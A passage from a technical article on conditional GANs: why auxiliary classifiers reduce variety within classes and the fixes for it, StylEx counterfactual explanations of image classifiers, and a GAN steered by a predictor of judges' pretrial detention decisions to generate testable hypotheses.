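Weights below about 3.4 do no harm in this example, whereas in the $a$, $b$, $c$ example any positive weight removes some of $b$. The difference arises because the realism term here, $|1 - v|$, rises steeply on both sides of the right answer. An ordinary discriminator's loss is flat there, so even a weak push from the classifier moves the generator away from that answer.

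Bazrafkan, Javidnia and Corcoran (2018), in *Versatile Auxiliary Classifier with Generative Adversarial Network (VAC+GAN)*, proved for two classes that lowering the classifier's loss drives the generated classes apart, and presented this as evidence that their method works rather than as a fault. They generated male and female faces with a weight of 0.003 on the classifier. The faces varied more, both within each sex and between the sexes, than those from a model that received the label but had no classifier. The bias may be too weak to notice with two classes and so small a weight. Their similarity measures also could not show whether androgynous faces had become rarer.

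### When generated images train the classifier

The original AC-GAN trains its classifier on generated images as well as real ones, so it is a small closed loop. Hou and colleagues showed that the ideal classifier is then

$$C^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x,y) + q(x,y)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

If the generator matches the data, this equals $p(y \mid x)$ again, and the entropy term still pushes it away from the match.

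Once the generator has moved, the loop can reinforce the bias. In the three-image example, suppose the generator stops drawing $b$ for class 1 but still draws it half the time for class 2. The classifier is then trained on $b$ with label 2 more often than with label 1, and the probability it assigns to class 1 for $b$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The score for drawing $b$ as class 1 drops from −0.69 to −1.10, which makes the generator even less likely to start drawing $b$ for class 1 again.

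A second proof by Dinh and colleagues shows that the loop can get stuck even when the real classes do not overlap. Real images of the two classes lie on two parallel line segments, which a straight line can separate without error. If the generator starts by drawing each class on the other class's segment, the classifier can settle on a line that assigns every generated image to the class it was generated for but misclassifies 65% of the real images. With a large enough weight on the classifier's term in the loss, no small change to the generator or the classifier then lowers the loss. The researchers chose the starting point and gave the generator only one adjustable number, so the proof doesn't show how often ordinary training gets stuck this way.

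### A twin classifier

Gong and colleagues cancelled the entropy term by adding a second classifier. This twin trains only on generated images and learns to predict the label given to the generator. The generator's loss still falls when the first classifier predicts the label correctly, but it rises when the twin does.

An ideal twin outputs $q(y \mid x)$, and the average logarithm of this output is $-H_Q(Y \mid X)$. Adding that average to the generator's loss cancels the entropy term and leaves the two divergences. The twin shares most of its layers with the first classifier, so it adds little computation.

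On digits arranged as in the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the share of 0s stayed close to the correct 50% at every weight from 0.5 to 3. Gong and colleagues then compared TAC-GAN, their twin-classifier model, with AC-GAN on photographs, using a weight of 1 for both. Switching from AC-GAN to TAC-GAN lowered FID from 82.45 to 7.22 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 184.41 to 23.75 on ImageNet, and from 95.70 to 29.12 on photographs of 200 people, with each person as a class. AC-GAN drew nearly the same face every time for a given person.

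These gaps probably overstate what the twin contributes, because AC-GAN needs a weight much smaller than 1 to do well. When Hou and colleagues gave AC-GAN its best weight, 0.2, its FID on CIFAR-100 was 11.24, compared with 10.38 for TAC-GAN.

### Separate labels for real and generated images

Hou and colleagues argue that AC-GAN's basic problem is that its classifier does not know how common an image is among the generated ones. An ideal discriminator's answer contains that information, but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Their model, ADC-GAN, therefore uses a classifier with two labels for each class, such as "real dog" and "generated dog". The generator's loss falls as the first label's probability rises and increases with the second's. With an ideal classifier, each generated pair has the score

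$$\log \frac{C(\text{real } y \mid x)}{C(\text{generated } y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)}$$

An image that the generator produces too often gets a low score, and one that it produces too rarely gets a high score. The whole term reduces to $\text{KL}(Q(x,y) \,\|\, P(x,y))$, which is the divergence a designer would want.

The three-image example shows how the methods differ. The table gives the loss from the classifier terms, assuming that the classifiers are ideal and that class 2 behaves like class 1.

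| Method | Draws a and b equally | Draws only a |
|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 0.347 | 0 |
| TAC-GAN | 0 | 0 |
| ADC-GAN | 0 | 0.693 |

AC-GAN's classifier rewards the generator for dropping $b$. TAC-GAN's pair of classifiers neither rewards nor penalises the omission, so restoring $b$ depends on the discriminator. ADC-GAN's classifier penalises the omission without help from the discriminator. In a test on overlapping bell curves with no discriminator, ADC-GAN still recovered the curves, while AC-GAN produced almost a single value per class.

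Hou and colleagues object that TAC-GAN's objective is contradictory, since it lowers one divergence and raises the other. With ideal classifiers there is no real contradiction, because the difference between the two divergences equals the average divergence between $q(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, which is never negative and is zero when the labels are right. Real classifiers are not ideal, though, and in Hou and colleagues' experiments TAC-GAN's training diverged on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Unbiased Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE* replaces the twin classifier with a different estimator of how much information the generated images carry about their labels.

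### How much variety came back

Hou and colleagues also compared these methods with the projection discriminator from *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (2018), which has no classifier. It takes an image and a label together and judges whether the pair is real, so it can notice if class 1 never contains $b$. Its score is

$$D(x,y) = h(x)^{\top} e(y) + b(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is a list of features of the image, $e(y)$ is a list of numbers learned for the label, and $b(x)$ scores the image's realism without the label.

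In the table, "within-class FID" compares real and generated images separately for each class. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-100 FID | CIFAR-100 within-class FID | Tiny-ImageNet FID | Tiny-ImageNet within-class FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 11.24 | 83.06 | 25.02 | 99.04 |
| TAC-GAN | 10.38 | 79.59 | 21.12 | 95.48 |
| Projection | 8.70 | 51.15 | 26.10 | 66.23 |
| ADC-GAN | 8.12 | 49.24 | 19.02 | 63.05 |

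Ordinary FID misses much of the problem. On Tiny-ImageNet, AC-GAN has a slightly better FID than the projection discriminator but is far worse within classes. The twin classifier improves the within-class figures only a little. The scores for AC-GAN and TAC-GAN may also be too favorable, because Hou and colleagues used each method's best point in training, and AC-GAN later diverged on every dataset.

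Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, measures variety more directly. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, recall was 0.36 for AC-GAN, 0.60 for TAC-GAN, 0.68 for projection and 0.70 for ADC-GAN.

ADC-GAN did not outperform projection in every test. On ImageNet, with training batches of 256 images, ADC-GAN reached an FID of 11.65, against 16.36 for BigGAN, a large GAN with a projection discriminator. With batches of 2,048 and the same number of steps for both, BigGAN did better, with an FID of 7.89 against 9.46 for ADC-GAN. Hou and colleagues ran ADC-GAN only once at each batch size and did not tune its weight. Projection has a weakness too. Dinh and colleagues proved that badly chosen label vectors can push the generator away from the right distribution.

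### A separate cause of collapse

The entropy term only partly explains why AC-GAN did worse with more classes. In *Rebooting ACGAN*, Kang, Shim and colleagues (2021) found another cause early in training. The gradient for the classifier's weights depends on the size of the image's features and on how wrong the classifier is. With many classes, the classifier is wrong most of the time at first, and the features also grow, so the gradient explodes. Training then focuses on classifying images and does little to make them look real.

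Scaling every list of features to length 1 prevented this early collapse on Tiny-ImageNet. Kang and colleagues also changed the classifier's loss to compare images with one another and ignore those the classifier already handles comfortably. According to Hou and colleagues, the resulting model keeps the original bias because its classifier still does not account for how common an image is among the generated ones. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, the model's recall was 0.60, about the same as TAC-GAN's.

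### Class labels in current generators

Kang and colleagues describe projection as the standard for GANs by 2021, and *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024) lists the StyleGAN family among the models that use it. Early models attached the label to the generator's latent code, but *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) notes that feeding the label into each layer works better. Auxiliary classifiers are still used. The GAN in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) has both a projection discriminator and a classification branch. Because AC-GAN produces little variety within classes, *Beyond a Single Mode* (2025) tested alternatives for generating medical images, including projection and the TAC-GAN and ADC-GAN classifiers.

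Most diffusion models train on labelled images and take the label as an input, so they need no classifier. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) describes the usual design for transformer-based models, in which the label and the current noise level together set how each layer scales and shifts its values. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) drops the label 10% of the time during training, so the same network also learns to work without one.

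A user can then combine the network's predictions with and without the label, a method called classifier-free guidance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls it a mainstay of the largest practical diffusion models. Strong guidance also improves class accuracy but reduces variety. Users can set its strength when they make an image, whereas AC-GAN fixes the classifier's weight during training. Some single-step generators offer the same control, including one in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) that reached an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

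## StylEx, a GAN trained to explain a fixed classifier

In the GANs described so far, a classifier's errors spoil the images. StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), generates images to reveal such errors. It shows the user which visible features change the output of an already trained classifier. Suppose a classifier that sorts faces into "young" and "old" gives a higher "old" score to faces with glasses. StylEx should then produce a copy of a face with glasses added, which the classifier scores as older, even if glasses are a poor guide to age.

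Such a picture is a counterfactual explanation, which shows how an image would have to differ for the classifier to give a different answer. Replacing a cat with an unrelated dog changes everything at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The difference must also be one that a person can recognise. An adversarial example, a slightly altered image that misleads the classifier, usually contains no change that a person could describe. Heatmaps, the most common kind of visual explanation, mark where the classifier responds but can't show whether the size or the colour of the marked part mattered.

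### The networks and the consistency loss

StylEx combines a frozen classifier $C$ with three networks that train together. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a latent code. The generator $G$ receives this code, with the classifier's output for the photograph attached, and produces a reconstruction:

$$x' = G(E(x), C(x))$$

The third network is a discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructions from photographs.

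The generator is a version of StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a list of numbers called a style vector controls each layer. The style vectors together make up the StyleSpace, and changing one number in it often changes one visible feature and little else. StylEx computes these numbers from the latent code and the classifier's output, which helps the StyleSpace include features that affect the classifier.

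The training loss is a sum of four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual GAN loss, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a term from StyleGAN2 that makes the image respond smoothly to the latent code. $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the reconstruction is from the photograph in three ways: in pixels, in the features of a pretrained network, and in the codes that the encoder gives the two images. A reconstruction can do well on all of these and still omit a small lesion in a photograph of a retina, in which case no later edit could show that the classifier responds to the lesion. The last part, the consistency loss, addresses this:

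$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's output for the reconstruction and its output for the photograph.

Unlike the cross-entropy term in the combined loss, the consistency loss does not reward a higher score. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "dog", raising the reconstruction's score from 0.6 to 0.99 would lower the cross-entropy but raise the consistency loss from 0 to 0.46. The consistency loss also does not use the true label. If the classifier mistakes a dog in the photograph for a cat, the loss is low only when the classifier makes the same mistake on the reconstruction.

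However, the loss compares only the classifier's two outputs, not the image features that produced them. The generator receives $C(x)$ as an input, so it could in principle learn to add a faint pattern that triggers the right output without drawing the feature that triggered it in the photograph. The reconstruction loss and the discriminator penalise conspicuous patterns, but may not penalise faint ones.

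### The search for influential features

Once training is over, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier. To find what makes it answer "dog", AttFind takes a set of images that the classifier labels "cat". It moves each style coordinate $s$ up and down in turn, generates the edited image $\tilde x$, and records the change in the logit for "dog":

$$\Delta = C_{\text{dog}}(\tilde x) - C_{\text{dog}}(x)$$

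AttFind averages this change over the images and selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average. It ignores any coordinate that raises the score in both directions. It then sets aside the images on which the selected coordinate had a large effect, since that coordinate is enough to explain them, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no images remain or it has found a preset number of coordinates.

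To explain the classifier's answer for one photograph, the user can rank the selected coordinates by how much changing each one alone affects the answer. If no single change flips the answer, the user can add changes one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step, until it flips. For one diseased leaf, combining three changes that each had a small effect turned the answer from "sick" to "healthy".

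### How often the features flipped the answer

*Explaining in Style* tested the method on seven classifiers, all at least 95% accurate on their test sets. Two classified faces by perceived age and perceived gender. The others distinguished cats from dogs, species of wild cat, 200 species of bird, healthy leaves from sick ones, and retinas with and without diabetic macular oedema, a swelling that can damage sight. For six of the seven classifiers, the researchers changed up to ten of the top coordinates on 1,000 random images and counted how often the classifier's output changed to a different class.

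The StylEx paper compared StylEx with two alternatives. One ran AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. The other was an earlier method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind on ordinary StyleGAN2 | Method of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
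| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The low figures for the earlier method show that a feature can differ between two classes without having much effect on the classifier's output. Including the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces, probably because an ordinary face generator already draws glasses, hair and eyebrows well. It mattered much more for retinas, because the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking ones, so the search had no signs of disease to find.

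The classifier that guided the generator's training also judged whether each image had flipped, so flipping every retinal image doesn't show whether the generator learned to draw the disease or just a pattern that changes this particular classifier's output. The top retinal features did match known signs of the disease, which favours the first explanation. For cats and dogs, ten changes flipped only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip 94%, because the two animals differ in so many ways.

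The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the features. Participants saw two animations of one feature, then chose which of two further animations showed the same feature. Guessing would give 50%. They were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. The earlier method scored between 65% and 91%. Its highest score was for leaves, even though its leaf features rarely changed the classifier's decision, so a feature that people recognise easily may have little effect on the classifier. In a second study, participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top feature of the age classifier.

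### Two reproductions

Google released a notebook with one trained model but not the training code, which it said depended on internal software. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, therefore had to work out the architecture from the released model and correspondence with Lang. They rebuilt the classifier, encoder and generator in PyTorch, a different programming framework, and copied in the original weights.

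With those weights, AttFind selected the same top four features for perceived age: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. Thirty participants identified features correctly 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age, close to the original results. But for one face, the original paper gives a probability of 17%, while the rebuilt classifier and Google's released one both gave 39%.

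These results support the search and the claim that people can recognise what it finds. They don't test the claim that training with the classifier produces better features, which would require training new models with and without it. The original training took about a week on eight graphics processors. Van de Geijn and colleagues tried a much smaller version on images of the digits 8 and 9, but training was unstable and often got stuck. In the run they show, the classifier had failed and labelled every image "8", so the generator in effect trained without a classifier.

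Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a separate study also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rewrote the training code and trained low-resolution models on three datasets. The 54 participants in their user study could identify the features "to a certain degree", and the features were distinct and could flip the classifier's decision. They caution that their poorer images make direct comparison with the original impossible. They also found that the more features they changed, the higher the FID, meaning the images were further from real ones. An explanation that needs 40 changes, as many did for cats and dogs, may therefore rest on images for which the classifier's test accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability.

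### Medical images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applied StylEx to eight classifiers for photographs of the outer eye and retina and for chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each feature StylEx found was and why it might be associated with the label.

The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 80% or more. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Four of the eight classifiers fell below 80%, including those for smoking and poorly controlled blood sugar, which reached only about 70%. StylEx can still show which features a weak classifier responds to, but those features are a less reliable guide to the disease.

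Several features matched what doctors already look for. The cataract score rose with spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the eye, and the score for an abnormal chest X-ray rose with an enlarged left ventricle. Wider retinal veins, which earlier research had linked to smoking, raised the smoking score. The panel attributed other features to how the data was produced or to confounding, in which a third factor influences both the feature and the label.

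| Prediction | Change that raised the score | The panel's suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Both eyeliner and low haemoglobin are associated with sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Bedside X-rays vary more in exposure, and sicker patients get more of them |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | A thinner pale ring around the cornea, which normally suggests a younger patient | The screening programme refers the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier |
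| Black race | Collarbones lower relative to the lungs | White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the standard ones |

Lang and colleagues had some evidence for the eyeliner explanation. Their classifier also predicted sex, and adding eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Similarly, a thicker ring around the cornea raised the predicted probability that the patient was over 60. But these checks only show how the classifier's outputs change together. A stronger test would be to retrain the haemoglobin classifier on patients without makeup and see whether its accuracy fell.

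The collarbone explanation is weaker. The panel suggested two medical reasons for an association, but both predicted the opposite direction. Only the make-up of this dataset seemed to explain it, and the researchers say that a complete explanation needs further work. Changes can also be hard to name. The paper's results describe the darker X-rays as overexposed, while its summary calls them underexposed, and the experts could not put some other changes into words. Lang and colleagues present the panel's explanations as hypotheses and say that the method cannot establish causes. The same caution applies to a GAN that other researchers steered with a predictor of judges' jail decisions.

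### From a flipped answer to a feature in use

Two conditions must hold before a flipped answer shows that the classifier uses the visible feature to classify real photographs. The visible change, and not something else in the edited image, must have moved the score, and the classifier must respond in the same way to that change in a real photograph.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how both can fail. The log-odds were $2x + 10u$, and $u$ was zero in every real image. Suppose a style coordinate raises $x$ by 0.1, which a viewer can see, and also raises $u$ by 0.1, which is too faint to notice. The log-odds rise by 1.2, and the viewer credits all of it to $x$. The same visible change in a real image would raise them by only 0.2. The classifier does use $x$, but the explanation exaggerates its effect sixfold. If the coefficient of $x$ were zero, the edit could still flip the classifier's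 answer, and the explanation would be entirely wrong.

Poor reconstruction can mislead in a similar way. The total change in the score has two parts:

$$C(\tilde x) - C(x) = \big[C(\tilde x) - C(x')\big] + \big[C(x') - C(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the reconstruction error. The consistency loss keeps the reconstruction error small, at least for images like those in training, but it doesn't constrain the effect of the edit because it applies only to reconstructions.

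The discriminator may not constrain edited images either. According to van de Geijn and colleagues, Lang's team tried two training methods. One used only codes from real photographs, and the other alternated these with random codes, whose images had to pass the discriminator as real. Only the first converged in the reproduction, and it was unclear which had produced the published results. With the first method, the discriminator is trained only on photographs and unedited reconstructions, so nothing directly requires an edited face to look real.

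AttFind rejects coordinates that raise the score in both directions, which is a partial safeguard. The medical study used this rule to remove features that took an image outside the range of real ones. But a coordinate that adds a misleading pattern when moved one way and removes it when moved the other would still pass. The studies with participants can't detect such a pattern, since they test only whether people recognise the visible change.

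A feature's absence from the list is also only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. The ordinary retinal generator could not draw disease, so its edits never changed the classifier's decision, and a user who trusted it might have concluded that the classifier did not respond to visible lesions. StylEx reduces this risk but still depends on how well its generator draws. Lang and colleagues expect it to struggle with images that vary widely in background, pose and distance, such as photographs of skin conditions.

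*Explaining in Style* notes that its edited images show a change in the classifier's output, but not necessarily in the true label. The classifier might also respond differently to real photographs. This is easy to test for some features, such as glasses, because researchers could photograph the same people with and without them and compare the scores. For a feature such as bone density in an X-ray, they would have to compare different patients who are otherwise similar, which reintroduces confounding.

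### Later critiques and successors

Many later methods search for counterfactuals with diffusion models instead of GANs, but they face the same problem. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that limiting the search to realistic images is not enough, because the smallest realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction may still be an adversarial example. It also says that most existing methods have no mechanism to deal with this.

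*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: the image must be realistic, similar realistic images must also receive the new label, and the change must point in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive near its decision boundary. Nobody can check these directly for real images, so the paper uses substitutes. One, a form of the held-out test, is to train a second classifier and count how many of the flips also work on it. This would help to show whether the 100% for retinas came from a pattern specific to one network. Like other held-out tests, it would probably not flag an association such as the eyeliner, but that is not a drawback here because the user wants to find such associations.

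*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) drops the generator. It points out that a counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned model of plausible images, or an artefact of the optimisation, and that these can be hard to tell apart. Its method changes an image using only the evidence that a separate analysis has identified as relevant to the classifier. The changes therefore can't come from a generator, but the method also lacks the prior that kept earlier searches from ending in static.

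*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the two main drawbacks of StylEx as having to train a GAN for every classifier and needing people to label the features. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) avoid both with DiffEx, which they present in *Explaining in Diffusion*. First, a vision-language model, which takes images and text, lists features that might matter, from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". An existing text-to-image model edits each feature into sample images, and DiffEx averages the classifier's scores for the results. It keeps the most influential general features, then tries their subtypes and keeps those that raise the score further.

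On the leaf and retina classifiers, DiffEx found features that StylEx had not, including macular holes (small breaks at the centre of the retina) and the colour of leaf veins. But the image editor is trained without the classifier, so it may draw a macular hole that does not look like a real one. DiffEx is also limited to the features that the vision-language model lists, whereas StylEx can find features that nobody has thought of, like the eyeliner.

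## A GAN steered by a predictor of judges' jail decisions

StylEx uses the classifier when training its generator. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, instead trained a GAN and a predictor separately and connected them afterwards. The predictor estimates from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge will jail the defendant until trial. The researchers used it to steer the GAN towards faces with a higher or lower predicted chance of jail and asked people what had changed. They then tested the answers on real photographs, which can reveal when a feature appeared only because the steering exploited an error.

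### Predicting the judge from a photograph

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of about 51,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained their models on 22,696 of these, reported results on another 9,604, and left 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the paper. Judges detained about 23% of the defendants.

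The predictor is an image classifier that uses only the pixels of the mug shot. Its AUC was 0.625, meaning that it correctly ranked 62.5% of pairs of one detained and one released defendant. A model that also used the charge, prior record, age and gender reached 0.780. The photograph alone accounted for 0.125 of the 0.280 gain over guessing, or about 45%. Measured by variance explained instead of AUC, that share is about 27%.

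People did much worse, picking the detained defendant 51.4% of the time when they saw pairs of real mug shots and earned money for correct guesses. Their task was harder than the network's, though, because the two defendants in each pair had the same gender and race and were close in age.

An AUC of 0.625 is still low, since the network ranks more than a third of pairs wrongly even on real photographs. It also predicts only the judge's decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan explicitly reject the idea that a face shows who will commit a crime.

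The network's predictions partly reflected known influences on judges, such as the defendant's gender and skin tone. But all the known features together, including how trustworthy or attractive a face looked to other people and their guesses about which defendant the judge would jail, explained only 22% of the variation in the predictions. The steering was meant to show what else the predictions depended on.

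### Why the pixel gradient destroys the face

The obvious method is to change the photograph in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$x' = x + \eta\, \nabla_x m(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the predicted probability of detention for image $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a network that predicts age. The predicted age changed, but the picture no longer looked like a real face. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the same failure.

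A colour mug shot of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and only a tiny share of the possible combinations look like a face. Neighbouring pixels on a cheek, for example, have to change together. Moving in almost any direction in pixel space breaks some such rule. Real mug shots hardly vary in those directions, so training does little to determine how the predictor responds to changes along them. The gradient includes these accidental responses along with the useful ones. In the earlier example with log-odds of $2x + 10u$, the gradient pointed mostly along $u$, which was zero in every real image.

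### Moving through the latent code

To keep the faces realistic, Ludwig and Mullainathan searched the latent code of a GAN instead. An appendix to their 2023 working paper describes the procedure. The generator is a StyleGAN2 trained on 33,100 mug shots, and its latent code $z$ has 512 numbers. Starting from a random code, the search repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow z \pm \alpha\, \nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

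with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. The plus sign raises the predicted risk of detention and the minus sign lowers it, so running the search both ways from one code gives a pair of related faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this morphing. The generator and the predictor both stay frozen.

The chain rule explains why this works better:

$$\nabla_z\, m(G(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x m(x)$$

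The factor $\partial G/\partial z$ describes how the pixels change together when one number in the code changes. If no small change in the code can produce a certain pattern of pixels, that pattern adds nothing to the gradient, however strongly the predictor responds to it.

The protection depends on how accurate the generator is. Suppose a small change in the code moves $x$ by 1 unit and $u$ by 0.02. The log-odds then rise by $2 + 0.2 = 2.2$, and $u$ accounts for 9% of the rise. If a slightly less accurate generator moves $u$ by 0.2 instead, $u$ accounts for half of the rise, though it still moves only a fifth as far as $x$. A viewer might not notice the difference between the two generators.

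StyleGAN2 also takes random noise at many of its layers, up to 512 by 512 numbers per layer, which the search can change. According to the working paper, changing all of these numbers freely would again let the search move away from realistic faces. The researchers therefore fixed the noise in the eight earliest layers, made the steps a hundred times smaller in the other seven, and shrank them further as the search went on.

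They also stopped the search once the predicted risk fell to 10% or rose to 35%, values in the lowest and highest tenths of the network's predictions. The searches that produced static and abstract patterns had no such limit. A moderate score doesn't guarantee an ordinary image, but it makes the search less likely to move far from one.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried an existing model of synthetic faces and found that the mug shots in their data did not correspond to its faces in any meaningful way, so a GAN trained on other faces would not have been enough.

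### A trial with age

Before applying the method to detention, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested it on age, where they knew what people ought to see. They showed each participant 50 pairs of faces, said that the faces in each pair differed in some hidden feature, and asked which face had more of it. Participants learned the right answer after each pair. Over the last 40 pairs, they chose the older face 97.8% of the time. When asked to describe the difference, they mentioned age or hair colour in 81.5% of their answers.

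The descriptions are more informative than the 97.8% score. People who receive feedback could reach that score by learning to spot any consistent difference, including a flaw in the images, but they would not describe a flaw as age. However, the trial was easy in other ways. Age is obvious to people, and the network could tell younger defendants from older ones almost perfectly, whereas detention is not obvious to people and the network predicts it much less accurately.

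### What people saw in the detention morphs

In Ludwig and Mullainathan's example pair, morphing raised a man's predicted risk of detention from 13% to 41%. They showed 50 such pairs to each of 54 participants, paid them for correct answers and told them after each pair which face had the higher predicted risk. Accuracy began close to chance, rose by more than 10 percentage points after 20 pairs, and reached 67% after 30.

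This shows that the morphs contain a visible difference that people can learn. It provides no evidence about judges, because no judge saw these faces. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, so participants would also have earned money for learning one of the network's mistakes.

Participants described what had changed with words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories, and nearly 40% of participants had described how well-groomed the defendant looked. This result did not seem to depend on a few unusual pairs, since people who had seen mostly different images mentioned grooming almost as often.

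The researchers then looked for another feature by making morphs that kept grooming constant. They could have trained a network to predict grooming and removed its gradient from each step, but they rejected this because the network's errors would build up over hundreds of steps. The errors would not cancel out, because grooming is correlated with predicted detention. A search for higher detention risk would tend to exploit the grooming network by finding faces whose grooming had changed without the network detecting it.

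Instead, they retrained the detention predictor on pairs of detained and released defendants with the same grooming rating and skin tone. Grooming could no longer help this predictor, so following its gradient should have had little effect on grooming. Some of the new morphs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. About 22% of the comments from 52 new participants mentioned a wider, rounder or fuller face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

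### Testing the features on real mug shots

For the decisive check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 people rate unaltered mug shots, rather than generated images, on a nine-point scale for each feature. They then compared the ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' actual decisions.

The comparison with the judges' decisions matters more, because a feature could be closely related to the network's predictions but unrelated to detention if it were part of the network's error. The table gives the results for the 9,604 validation cases, where a standard deviation is a little over one point on the rating scale.

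| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in predicted detention for a rating one standard deviation higher | 1.7 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |
| Fall in actual detention for a rating one standard deviation higher | 2.0 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |
| Gap in actual detention between the top and bottom quarters | 5.5 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

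Judges therefore detained well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. Both gaps in the last row are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The main findings were similar in the 19,009 cases the researchers had held back until the end.

The evidence is stronger for the heavy-faced feature than for grooming. Its relation to detention barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 percentage points per point on the scale, after adjusting for the other new feature, demographics, known facial features and people's guesses about the judge. For grooming, the figure fell from 2.0 to 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5, so it is on the edge of statistical significance. Some of the measures adjusted for, such as how competent or attractive a person looks, may themselves reflect grooming, so the adjustment could hide a real effect. The grooming ratings are also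 noisy. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, though averaging about eleven ratings per photograph reduces the noise.

Together, the two features account for only 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions, compared with 3.3% for the network's predictions. The previously known features explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding these two raised that to 27%. As Dell and Rambachan point out, most of what the network responds to is still unidentified.

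### From correlation to cause

Grooming and a fuller face could correlate with detention without influencing judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for signs of poor mental health and low social status, and the two features still predicted detention after the researchers controlled for these ratings. In another experiment, participants played the judge and saw pairs of synthetic defendants with a charge and a criminal record. The researchers randomly morphed the faces to make the defendants look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced.

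Participants were more likely to detain the less well-groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants. Because people made these decisions, the result is harder to attribute to a hidden pattern that affects only a network. The effects were small, however, at 1.3 percentage points for grooming, again on the edge of significance, and 1.9 for a fuller face in the working paper, even though the faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations. The participants were also online workers rather than judges, and the morphs inevitably changed other aspects of the face. The journal paper suggests a field experiment, such as improving defendants' grooming before they appear in court.

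### What the GAN cannot draw

As with StylEx, the search can find only features that the generator can draw, a limit that Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge. For instance, none of the county's mug shots shows glasses or a hat, so their GAN had no examples of either to learn from. If a judge reacts to a defendant's glasses in court, this method cannot discover it.

Recall gives a rough idea of how much the GAN misses. Ludwig and Mullainathan report a recall of 0.57 for a version trained on men, so 43% of the men's mug shots have no close match among the images it can produce. This is still a good result for such a generator, since StyleGAN models trained on a well-known collection of ordinary portraits reached 0.49 at best. Recall does not show which features are missing, and the same GAN's very low FID, 1.71, does not reflect these gaps.

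A feature also reaches the final list only if participants notice it and can put it into words, so the list leaves out real patterns that are too subtle or unfamiliar to describe.

### Are adversarial examples too rare to matter?

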